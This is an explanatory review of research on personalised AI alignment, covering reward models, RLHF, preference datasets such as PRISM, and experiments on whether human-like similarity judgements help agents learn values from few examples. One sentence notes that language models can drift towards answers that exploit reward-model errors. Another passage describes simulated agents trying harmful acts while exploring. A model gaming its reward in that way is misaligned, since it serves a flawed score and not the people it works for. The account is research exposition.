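# Learning Individual Human Values for Personalised AI Alignment

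## What does it mean for an AI system to learn one person's values?

Value alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In most current methods, developers collect judgements from many people, fit one model to all the judgements, and give every user the result. Personalised alignment instead tries to fit a system's behaviour to what one person values, usually from a handful of that person's judgements. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn to continue a text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of the research uses much simpler agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

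### From judgements to a trained model

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which somebody asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

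A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, meant to predict how much people will like the response. Nobody observes that number directly. Researchers infer it from choices, with the help of the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

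$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only score differences, adding ten points to every response to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a single response's score means nothing by itself.

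Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure in three stages:

1. Developers train the language model to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. They collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.
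3. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A penalty in the last stage keeps the language model close to where it started. Without it, the model may drift towards answers that score well because of the reward model's errors. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

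### What pooling does to disagreement

The formula above has no variable for who made the choice. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. A pooled reward model is one fitted to everyone's combined pairs under that assumption.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when two users give opposite answers. User A prefers a formal response to a casual one, and User B prefers the casual one. If a model that pools both users' answers scores the formal response one point higher, it gives A's choice a probability of 73% and B's choice 27%, so the probability of seeing both choices is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. If the scores are equal, each choice gets 50% and the product rises to its maximum of 0.25. Fitting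 therefore drives the difference in scores to zero, and the model predicts 50% for both users, as if neither had a preference. A model with separate scores for each user could put the formal response two points ahead for A and two points behind for B, giving each user's actual choice a probability of 88%.

When the split is uneven, the pooled model predicts the majority's preference. If three users in four prefer the formal response, the best-fitting difference is about 1.1 points. The model then predicts a 75% chance that each user will prefer the formal response, so its best guess is always wrong for the fourth user. Collecting more data does not help if new users split the same way, because the difference stays the same.

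One fix keeps a single score for each answer, shared by all annotators, and gives each annotator a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference between two answers' scores. A low value moves the predicted probability of that annotator choosing either answer towards 50%, but no positive value can turn a preference for formal answers into a preference for casual ones. This approach models disagreement as error, which suits careless annotators but misdescribes people who want different things. A personalised reward model instead gives scores that depend on which user the system is serving.

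Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much accuracy can be lost by using one scoring rule for everyone. They used 60 artificial users whose preferences they had set, and these preferences conflicted on 37% of the response pairs. They compared rules by held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training for which a model correctly predicts the preferred response. One rule for the whole population reached 52%, where guessing scores 50%, and a rule fitted to each user's own pairs reached 91%.

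The researchers created that conflict deliberately, though, and real groups may agree far more. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, observe that personalisation adds nothing where everyone agrees, and that people's own inconsistency limits what it can add elsewhere. They looked at the five most active annotators in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. At least one of the five dissented on 49% of the items, but a majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time. A personalised model therefore has much less room to improve on the majority vote than it had with the artificial users.

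### The task and its demands

Researchers usually assume that the system has data from many earlier users and must learn the values of one new user. *PerSPL* (2026) makes all the pairs from the earlier, "seen" users available for training. The system then adapts to the new, "unseen" user with a small support set from that person and is tested on the same person's other pairs. Lee and colleagues divide each user's data in the same way.

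The size of the support set varies a lot. Eldagla and colleagues gave their system between 5 and 50 pairs from each new user, while Dong and colleagues used 30, 100 and 300. A result obtained with 300 pairs is weak evidence of how well a system can learn from a user who has provided only five.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) considers a version of the problem in which the system acts while it learns. Its example is a robot assistant that gets feedback from its owner after each action. The robot should need few examples, because the owner will not sit through hundreds or thousands of corrections. It should also do no harm while learning. If the owner penalises it for stealing candy, it should infer that it must avoid other acts the owner considers harmful, such as hurting somebody, before it has tried them. Held-out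 accuracy on preference pairs does not measure harm done during learning, so a system that did damage could still end up predicting its owner's choices very well.

Finally, the method must work for products with millions of users. Training a separate reward model for each user would be expensive, and most users would provide too little data. A common alternative is to fit one set of features for all users, such as brevity or formality, and learn only each user's weights, a short list of numbers for how much that user cares about each feature.

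### Two datasets of real people

Much of the evidence about personalisation with real people comes from two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant first filled in a survey that asked them, among other things, to describe in their own words their values and how an AI should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study, reproduces one such profile, in which a retired man aged 55 to 64 wrote that people are stronger in unity and achieve more by working together.

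The participants then held conversations with language models, normally six each. Two were on any subject, two on something that mattered to the participant, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Researchers turn these ratings into preference pairs by treating the higher-rated response as preferred. In the American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the models on offer.

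*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second dataset, Community Alignment, built with paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four responses to prompts set by the researchers and to their own prompts. They also explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
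|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by ten or more people | none | 2,582 |

Zhang and colleagues collected new data because they thought the responses in older datasets were too similar. People can only choose among the responses they are shown, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about ratings in general. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every candidate response is secular, their choice cannot show that they wanted a religious one.

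To see how common this is, Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. Only 15% of sets of four answers drawn independently from a model included one that leaned towards traditional values. When they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this technique for Community Alignment.

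They also trained models towards particular values on PRISM's prompts, using another language model, GPT-4o, to pick the preferred answers. Models trained on PRISM's original responses beat the untrained ones barely more often than chance. Those trained on the more varied responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. So when a method finds few personal differences in PRISM, the lack of variety in the responses may be as much the cause as any similarity between the people who judged them.

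### Values, preferences and style

A value is something a person holds to be good across many situations, such as honesty or fairness. A preference, in this field, is a choice between two responses on one occasion. A taste in style concerns form, such as length, formality or the use of bullet points. The three are easy to confuse because a single click on a preferred response can come from any of them. Someone who preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president may have cared about accuracy, liked the advice to check, or simply liked a fuller reply.

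The usual datasets consist of pairs of responses, with a record of which one a person preferred. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that a pair does not show why the person chose, how strongly they felt, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good. RLHF therefore treats a deep moral commitment and a passing liking alike. PRISM and Community Alignment are better than most datasets in this respect because they add written profiles and explanations, but methods that train only on the pairs do not use this extra information.

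In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of value alignment itself varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing.

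Researchers can partly measure how much style influences preference data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that annotators may pick a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised ratings, while refusals and phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them. Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings. This figure may understate the effect of length, because the researchers had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words. The other 94% is not a measure of values either, because it also includes noise and differences in answer quality.

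Asking people directly also has problems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what the PRISM participants wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But some of those who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few meant a willingness to voice unpopular views. What participants called important in the survey was also only weakly related to how they later judged the models.

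Philosophers have a more basic objection to learning from choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things an AI could align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that behaviour shows), informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel argues that revealed preferences are a poor guide to the rest because people choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and learn to want less when they have had little. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more mildly that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values but should not themselves be the target. This view seems more useful for personalisation, which has little else to learn from, but it leaves open what a given set of choices is evidence of.

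With few examples, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a person's values. Suppose a user has picked the shorter of two answers five times, and each time the shorter answer was also the more honest. A model that has learned to prefer short answers and one that has learned to prefer honest answers fit those five choices equally well. Their predictions differ only when the user asks a question to which the short answer is false.

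## Why would a human-like sense of similarity help an agent learn values from few examples?

When a person's few choices fit two scoring rules equally well, the learner's existing sense of similarity determines what it predicts next. Wynn and colleagues built a theory on this point, first posted in 2023 and presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. In their example, a robot assistant is penalised for stealing candy. It will become wary of other harmful acts if it groups acts the way its owner does, but it may only learn to avoid candy if it groups them by the objects involved.

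A representation is a mind's or model's internal description of things, and it determines which things that mind or model treats as similar. Representational alignment is how far two of them agree about which things are similar. Wynn and colleagues measure it by comparing the person's similarity scores with the agent's for every pair of acts on a list (1,225 pairs for 50 acts). They use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the pairs are ordered from least to most similar. It equals 1 if the two orders are identical, is near 0 if they are unrelated, and is negative if they tend to run in opposite directions.

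### From similarities to predictions

A kernel is a table or function that gives the similarity of any two items. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2005), explains how to build one from features, the numbers that describe each act. Multiplying the matching features of two acts and adding up the results gives one measure of their similarity. Several learning methods need only these sums, so a researcher can supply a table of similarities instead of the features. This substitution, called the kernel trick, lets Wynn and colleagues give an agent a table of people's similarity judgements without knowing what features lie behind them.

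Gaussian process regression, the method in their theory, turns such a table into predictions as follows:

1. Before any feedback, the agent expects every act to score zero, but is uncertain. It uses the similarity of two acts as their covariance, so if two acts are very similar, it expects their scores to be close.
2. The person scores a few acts, and the agent rules out every combination of scores that contradicts them.
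3. For a new act, the agent predicts the average score over the combinations that remain.

The last step has an exact solution because the method assumes that all the scores together follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The agent finds one weight for each judged act, so that the weights and the similarity table together reproduce the scores the person gave. It then multiplies each weight by the similarity between that judged act and the new one, and adds up the products. Kernel ridge regression, another common method, predicts with the same formula.

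### Two judged acts and one new act

Suppose the owner scores stealing candy at −0.8 and breaking a promise at −0.4. The new act is pocketing money that a friend left in the robot's care, which resembles both. Write $y_0$ and $y_1$ for the two scores, $c_p$ for the similarity between the two old acts, and $s^2$ for the variance, which is an act's similarity to itself. The weights $a_0$ and $a_1$ must satisfy

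$$s^2 a_0 + c_p a_1 = y_0, \qquad c_p a_0 + s^2 a_1 = y_1$$

Adding the two equations shows that $a_0 + a_1 = (y_0 + y_1)/(s^2 + c_p)$. If the new act is equally similar to both old acts, with similarity $c_g$, the prediction is $c_g$ times the sum of the weights:

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{s^2 + c_p}$$

In this example, $s^2 = 1$, and the owner's own table has $c_g = 0.6$ and $c_p = 0.2$. The table below compares an agent with these similarities to two agents that each have one of them wrong by 0.5.

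| Agent's table | $c_g$ | $c_p$ | Predicted score | Chance of a guess above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the owner's | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.60 | 17% |
| Old-to-new similarity too low | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 46% |
| Old acts rated too similar | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.42 | 29% |

The last column matters for safety. A Gaussian process also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, in this case a variance of $s^2 - 2c_g^2/(s^2 + c_p)$. Many agents explore by Thompson sampling. They draw a random guess for each act from the range that is still plausible, then take the act with the highest guess. If an agent's similarity measure barely connects the new act to the old ones, the agent has almost no reason to avoid the new act, and its guess for that act is above zero nearly half the time.

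Misjudging how similar the old acts are to each other does less harm. An agent that rates them as near-duplicates treats the two penalties as partly redundant, so it gives them less weight, but it still applies them to the new act. In the example, this mistake moves the prediction by 0.18, compared with 0.50 for misjudging how similar the old acts are to the new one.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that errors in old-to-new similarity do more harm than equal errors in old-to-old similarity. They do not state the condition for this, but it follows from their formula. Dividing the harm from an error in $c_p$ by the harm from an equal error in $c_g$ gives $c_g/(s^2 + c_p')$, where $c_p'$ is the agent's mistaken value. Old-to-new errors do more harm when $c_g < s^2 + c_p'$. This condition always holds when the variance is 1 and similarities are between 0 and 1. It can fail only if the agent rates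 the old acts as strongly opposed.

### More than two judged acts

The ordering is less secure with more examples. Wynn and colleagues extend their conclusion to any number of acts, but their printed general formula uses two different letters for the number of judged acts, and it does not reduce to the two-act result. With $n$ equally similar judged acts and a variance of 1, adding up the equations as before gives

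$$\text{prediction} = \frac{c_g \sum y}{1 + (n-1)\,c_p}$$

Old-to-new errors now distort the prediction more than old-to-old errors only when $c_g < c_p' + 1/(n-1)$. With 25 judged acts the last term is about 0.04, so the condition can easily fail. Suppose every similarity is really 0.3 and the average score is −0.6. With the correct table, the agent predicts −0.55 for the new act. If it lowers $c_g$ to 0.2, it predicts −0.37. If it lowers $c_p$ to 0.2 instead, it predicts −0.78, which is a larger error. As $n$ grows, the prediction approaches the average score multiplied by $c_g/c_p$, so both similarities matter about equally. The theory's emphasis on old-to-new similarity therefore best suits cases with very few examples, although Wynn and colleagues' experiment with human ratings mostly showed the same pattern with 25 acts.

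### A simulation with corrupted tables

To test the theory, Wynn and colleagues simulated agents choosing among 50 acts, each with a morality score between −3 and 3. In each round, an agent chose from ten of the acts and received the chosen act's score plus random noise. A run ended when the agent picked the most moral available act five times in a row.

Some agents got a similarity table computed from the true morality scores. The others got one computed after random numbers had replaced the scores of up to all 50 acts. The experiment included over 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner. The table below gives the correlation between representational alignment and four measures of performance.

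| Learner | Mean reward | Immoral acts taken | Different acts tried | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.75 | −0.80 | −0.77 | −0.74 |
| Kernel regression | 0.71 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.72 |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.61 |

Better-aligned agents earned more, did less harm and learned faster, whichever method they used. The researchers also ran an agent with no similarity table, which had to learn about each act separately. Below a certain level of alignment, agents with a table did worse than this one. That makes sense because a bad table spreads each piece of feedback to the wrong acts, while an agent without one changes only its estimate for the act it tried. The comparison slightly favours the agents with tables, since the agent without one learned only from successes and failures, not the numerical scores. With equally detailed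 feedback it would probably have done better, and a table would have needed to be more accurate to beat it.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers computed the similarity table from the morality scores. Two acts counted as similar exactly when they were about equally moral, so a perfect table already gave the agent most of what it had to learn. The simulation shows that damaging a good table hurts learning, but it cannot show that people's ordinary sense of similarity would provide a good table for learning their values.

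### What the theory assumes

The derivation above assumes that the new act is equally similar to every old one. Without that assumption, errors in the similarities can cancel out. In the example with two acts, the weights are −0.75 for stealing candy and −0.25 for breaking a promise. An agent that rated the new act's similarity to these as 0.5 and 0.9, instead of 0.6 for both, would still predict −0.6. So lower alignment does not always mean a worse prediction, even in this simple model.

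Wynn and colleagues link the correlation to the size of the errors by treating the entries of each table as independent random numbers with the same distribution. The typical gap between two matching entries is then proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. But real similarities are not independent, because if A is very similar to B and B is very similar to C, then A cannot be very different from C.

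Also, the rank correlation depends only on the order of the similarities, not their sizes. Squaring every entry in the owner's table would leave the order of the pairs unchanged, so alignment would still be 1. But the agent would then use 0.36 and 0.04 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, and would predict −0.42 instead of −0.6.

The most important assumption is that the person tends to give similar scores to acts they find similar. The theory measures how far the agent's prediction is from the one it would have made with the person's own table, and the latter prediction is correct only if this assumption holds. Someone might consider buying candy and stealing candy similar, since both are ways of getting candy, but approve of buying and condemn stealing. An agent with exactly that person's table would wrongly extend the penalty for stealing to buying.

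General research on kernels supports this concern. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) shows that how quickly a learner improves depends on how well its kernel fits the function it is learning. In the ideal case, the similarity of two items is the product of their true scores, and a single example is enough. If stealing candy scores −0.8 and hurting somebody scores −1, their similarity is 0.8 and stealing candy's similarity to itself is 0.64. From the score for stealing candy, the agent correctly predicts (0.8/0.64) × (−0.8) = −1 for hurting somebody. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) adds that a flexible kernel can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones.

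Wynn and colleagues found the same thing when they rewarded agents, on a scale from 0 to 100, for choosing acts with long written descriptions. During learning, agents using a similarity table based on description length earned 80 on average, while those using people's similarity judgements earned 70. When the reward was for morality instead, the length table earned 44 and the human table 80. A human-like representation helps only when it suits what the agent has to learn.

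### A U-shaped result in image models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, predicted that learners with moderate alignment would do worst. This seems to conflict with the steady improvement in the simulation. They measured alignment by how often a model and people gave the same answer to triplet questions of the form "is A more like B or more like C?" In their data, this measure was almost perfectly correlated (0.992) with the rank correlation of similarity scores, so the two pairs of results are comparable.

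In their theory, a teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student by answering triplet questions. Each answer carries one bit of information, but the student interprets it with its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree about a share $\epsilon$ of triplets, that share of the answers is in effect reversed, and each answer conveys only

$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon) \log_2 (1-\epsilon)$$

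bits. With 10% disagreement this is 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many answers. With 50% disagreement it is zero, and no number of answers will help. With 90% disagreement it rises back to 0.53, because a student who knows that most answers arrive reversed can simply flip them.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image-recognition models, using over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They gave each model 1 to 80 labelled examples of each new category. The five most aligned models learned best, and the five least aligned generally did better than the five closest to average. The pattern was similar when the models had to recognise familiar objects in paintings, toys and other renditions. By one measure of alignment, the top five got 62% right, the middle five 39% and the bottom five 51%.

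However, the statistical test measured each model's distance from the average model's alignment, whereas the theory predicts that learning is worst at 50% agreement. The results therefore show that models with unusually high or low alignment tend to learn better than typical ones, but they do not show that learning is worst at 50%. There is also no evidence that the least aligned models succeeded by flipping reversed answers. Many of them belonged to one family, BEiT, which had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Their representations may have suited the image categories in a way that people's similarity judgements do not capture.

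The two sets of results are compatible. Replacing morality scores with random numbers lowers alignment to about zero, or roughly 50% agreement on triplets. The simulation therefore covered only the half of the U-shaped curve where more alignment helps. An agent with a fixed table also cannot flip it. In the earlier example, an agent that set $c_g$ to −0.5 would predict +0.5 for pocketing the friend's money and would be inclined to try it.

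The tasks also differ. A model can recognise bicycles by features that people never use, so many representations may work well for that task. A moral score comes from a person, so that person's own representation is a more promising place to start, although an unfamiliar one could in principle fit the scores too. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for learning from few examples but not necessary.

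### Experiments that changed the alignment

Another weakness of the comparison of 491 models is that they also differed in size, design and training. A better test changes the alignment of one model and measures the effect. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) reports that most image models had low alignment when tested unmodified, and that a simple learned transformation could raise it. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) retrained several models to match people's judgements of which of three images was the odd one out. Before retraining, one model placed lizards close to plants with similar colours and textures; afterwards, it placed them with other animals. Given a single example of each category, the retrained models were more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons. Raising alignment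 therefore usually helped, although the U-shape implies that a partial increase could do harm.

More recent evidence from language models suggests that training on one value spreads more to similar values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. It then measured how far each model's choices shifted towards 66 values, most of which the model had not been trained on. It represented each value by comparing the model's internal activity on responses that followed the value with its activity on responses that went against it. The best similarity scores based on these representations had a correlation of 0.45 with the shifts, compared with 0.05 for scores based on written descriptions of the values.

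This fits the idea that a learner generalises according to its own similarities, though a correlation of 0.45 leaves much of the variation unexplained. The researchers did not compare the models' representations with people's, so the study does not test whether human-like similarities would lead to better values. It does suggest that comparing the names or definitions of two values is a poor way to predict what a model will learn.

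Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, reversed the roles and had machines teach 480 people. The teacher and the student saw the same items on a grid, but the researchers could shuffle the student's grid to reduce their alignment. The teacher revealed the labels of a few items, and the student had to guess the rest. Students did about as well with a teacher that had perfect labels and an alignment of 0.3 as with one that had 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8. The effect of alignment was less consistent when the correct groups were columns of the grid, apparently because people did not expect groups of that shape.

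In a further simulation without human participants, teachers chose examples for a class of students with different representations. Accuracy was high for a class of one and fell quickly as the class grew. This is a problem for personalisation because researchers usually build similarity tables by averaging many people's judgements. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that such an average may not represent any of those people. An agent could therefore match the average very closely and still generalise badly from what its own user says.

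## What happened when agents were taught ten human values?

In the simulation by Wynn and colleagues, the similarity table came from the same morality scores that the agent had to learn. Their main experiment instead used two separate groups of people. One group judged how similar 50 acts were to each other, and the other judged the acts themselves. The agents then had to learn the second group's judgements using the first group's similarity judgements.

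### The acts and the people who judged them

The acts came from the justice section of ETHICS, a public collection of moral scenarios. The researchers drew 50 entries at random and rewrote each as something an agent could do, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". Other acts include paying for a coffee, stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver and divorcing a wife who does not clean the house every day. Most are petty, and none involves violence against a person, so the experiment does not cover the researchers' own example of a leap from stealing candy to hurting somebody.

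Wynn and colleagues recruited 400 people online. Half of them rated how similar pairs of acts were, from 0 to 100. Each person rated 140 pairs, which gave about 23 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated the acts themselves from 0 to 100, with 20 people assigned to each of ten qualities:

- morality
- fairness
- honesty
- integrity
- loyalty
- compassion
- enjoyability
- difficulty
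- effect on popularity
- effect on social status

The researchers call all ten "human values", a label that clearly fits honesty and fairness but fits some of the others less well. Whether an act is hard to do, or would make somebody popular, is closer to a factual prediction about the act.

### How the agents learned

The agents' similarity tables came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The other four were OpenAI chat models, which the researchers asked to rate how related two acts were. The tables' representational alignment with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, with GPT-4's the highest. The main comparison is therefore between agents that match people poorly and agents that match them moderately.

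In each run, an agent could learn from only 25 of the 50 acts. At each of 1,000 steps, it faced ten acts, picked one, and received that act's average rating as a reward, with a little random noise added. It then took another 1,000 steps with the other 25 acts and no feedback, so its choices depended on what it could infer from the first 25. The researchers did this 100 times for each table and each value.

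The agents chose by Thompson sampling, which makes a random guess at each act's score, based on what the agent expects, and picks the act with the highest guess. Suppose an agent expects a familiar act to score 60, give or take 5, and an untried act to score 50, give or take 20. The untried act will get the higher guess about 31% of the time, so the agent will sometimes try it. If the act scores 30, the uncertainty almost disappears and the agent will hardly ever choose it again. This exploration lets an agent discover good acts, but it also leads the agent to do harm while learning.

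### Results on the unseen acts

The table below gives the correlation between an agent's representational alignment and its results. A "bad" act is one that people rated below 50.

| Value | Reward while learning | Bad acts while learning | Reward on unseen acts | Bad acts among unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
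| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like tables earned more on acts they had never tried and chose fewer bad ones. The relationship was weaker during learning, presumably because an agent could try each of the 25 acts and remember the result, so it relied less on similarity.

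The correlations also support the theory's claim that similarities between old and new acts matter most. When the researchers measured alignment only on pairs of one old and one new act, its correlation with reward on unseen acts rose to 0.77 for morality. The correlation was 0.50 when they used only pairs of old acts.

Wynn and colleagues report that nearly all of these correlations are significant at p < 0.0001, but this overstates the strength of the evidence. With 20 tables, a correlation would need to be about 0.45 to pass even the usual 5% threshold, so the calculation must treat each run as a separate observation, although 100 runs share each table. Averaging the runs would probably make the correlations stronger by removing noise, but it would leave only 20 language models, several of them closely related.

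In a further experiment, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of the human table into the language models' tables. Every agent improved on every measure as its table became more human-like. This is better evidence of causation than the comparison between models, which differ in many ways besides their alignment.

### The exception: difficulty

For difficulty, the agents earned more reward by choosing more challenging acts. Agents with more human-like tables did somewhat better while learning, but they tended to earn less reward on unseen acts (correlation −0.24).

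Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. An act one person finds hard may be easy for someone with different abilities, so the average of 20 ratings may not reflect any shared notion of difficulty. They suggest testing whether alignment with one person would help an agent learn these judgements. Their explanation is plausible, since enjoyability also depends on the person and has the next-weakest correlation. Checking it would require comparing how much raters disagreed about each value, but the published dataset contains only averages.

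The researchers report no significant effect for unseen acts, but the correlation of −0.24 is slightly further from zero than the 0.23 for enjoyability, which they count as significant. By that standard, more human-like tables made agents worse at judging the difficulty of new acts. Individual variation alone would not obviously explain this, since it should weaken the correlation rather than reverse it.

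### A control based on text length

Agents learned morality badly from Wynn and colleagues' similarity table based on description length, and they also did badly on unseen acts. This suggests that not just any orderly similarity table would have worked. The results below compare it with the table of people's own similarity ratings.

| Value to learn | Reward on unseen acts: human table | Length table | Bad acts in 1,000: human table | Length table |
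|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 71.3 | 51.6 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 85.4 | 51.1 | 3 | 430 |
| Honesty | 71.9 | 47.9 | 75 | 547 |
| Difficulty | 66.2 | 42.6 | 144 | 574 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 39.6 | 410 | 562 |

The human table performed best on all ten values. Its result on difficulty complicates the explanation above, because it shows that people's shared sense of similarity did carry useful information about which acts are hard. Something about the particular language models must also have contributed to the negative correlation.

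The control rules out only a weak alternative, since nobody would expect text length to predict morality. A harder test would have grouped the acts by something meaningful but morally irrelevant, such as where they take place. The comparison on unseen acts is also noisy. When the reward was text length itself, the length table should have scored much higher than the human table, but it averaged 44 and the human table averaged 48. The researchers traced this to a few runs in which the split between old and new acts happened to put the length table at a disadvantage.

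The results for compassion show how limited the benefit of similarity ratings can be. Even with people's own ratings, agents chose acts rated below 50 on 41% of steps. This may be partly because few of the 50 available acts are compassionate, as so many begin with "Refuse" or "Demand". Still, an agent with an excellent similarity table may be unsafe.

### Mildly bad acts during learning

Safe learning was one of the experiment's main aims, but for morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, better-aligned agents committed slightly more bad acts while learning, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22. They also earned higher average rewards.

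The better-aligned agents chose more acts rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. Counting bad acts gives both kinds equal weight, so an agent that often did something rated 49 would look worse than one that occasionally did something rated 3, though the second would clearly be more worrying in a home robot. The average reward is therefore the better guide here, although many pleasant acts can offset one terrible one. Neither measure gives extra weight to severe harm, which a measure of safe learning probably should.

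### Language models acting directly

The agents described so far used a similarity table from a language model and started with no other information. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models, from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, do the morality task themselves. At each step, a model read the acts tried so far and their rewards, followed by ten numbered options, and replied with a number.

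These models took almost no immoral actions. The worst averaged 2.9 such actions during learning, and most averaged less than one. Representational alignment had a correlation of 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral actions, so it accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in rank, respectively. The researchers attribute these weak correlations to a ceiling effect, in which every model does nearly perfectly and there is little variation to explain. Another 28 models, which had no chatbot training, refused to answer.

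This ceiling greatly limits the finding's relevance today. The simple agents learned that stealing was wrong only after somebody penalised it or a similar action. A chat model has learned this long before a user first talks to it, and the nine models in the test are several generations old. A current model hardly needs the user's feedback to learn morality that most people share, so the quality of its similarity judgements can make little difference there.

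More recent work confirms that models already agree with people on most items from the same collection. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 ETHICS items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority on 88% to 89% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On justice, the section from which Wynn and colleagues drew their acts, the models scored 82% to 88%.

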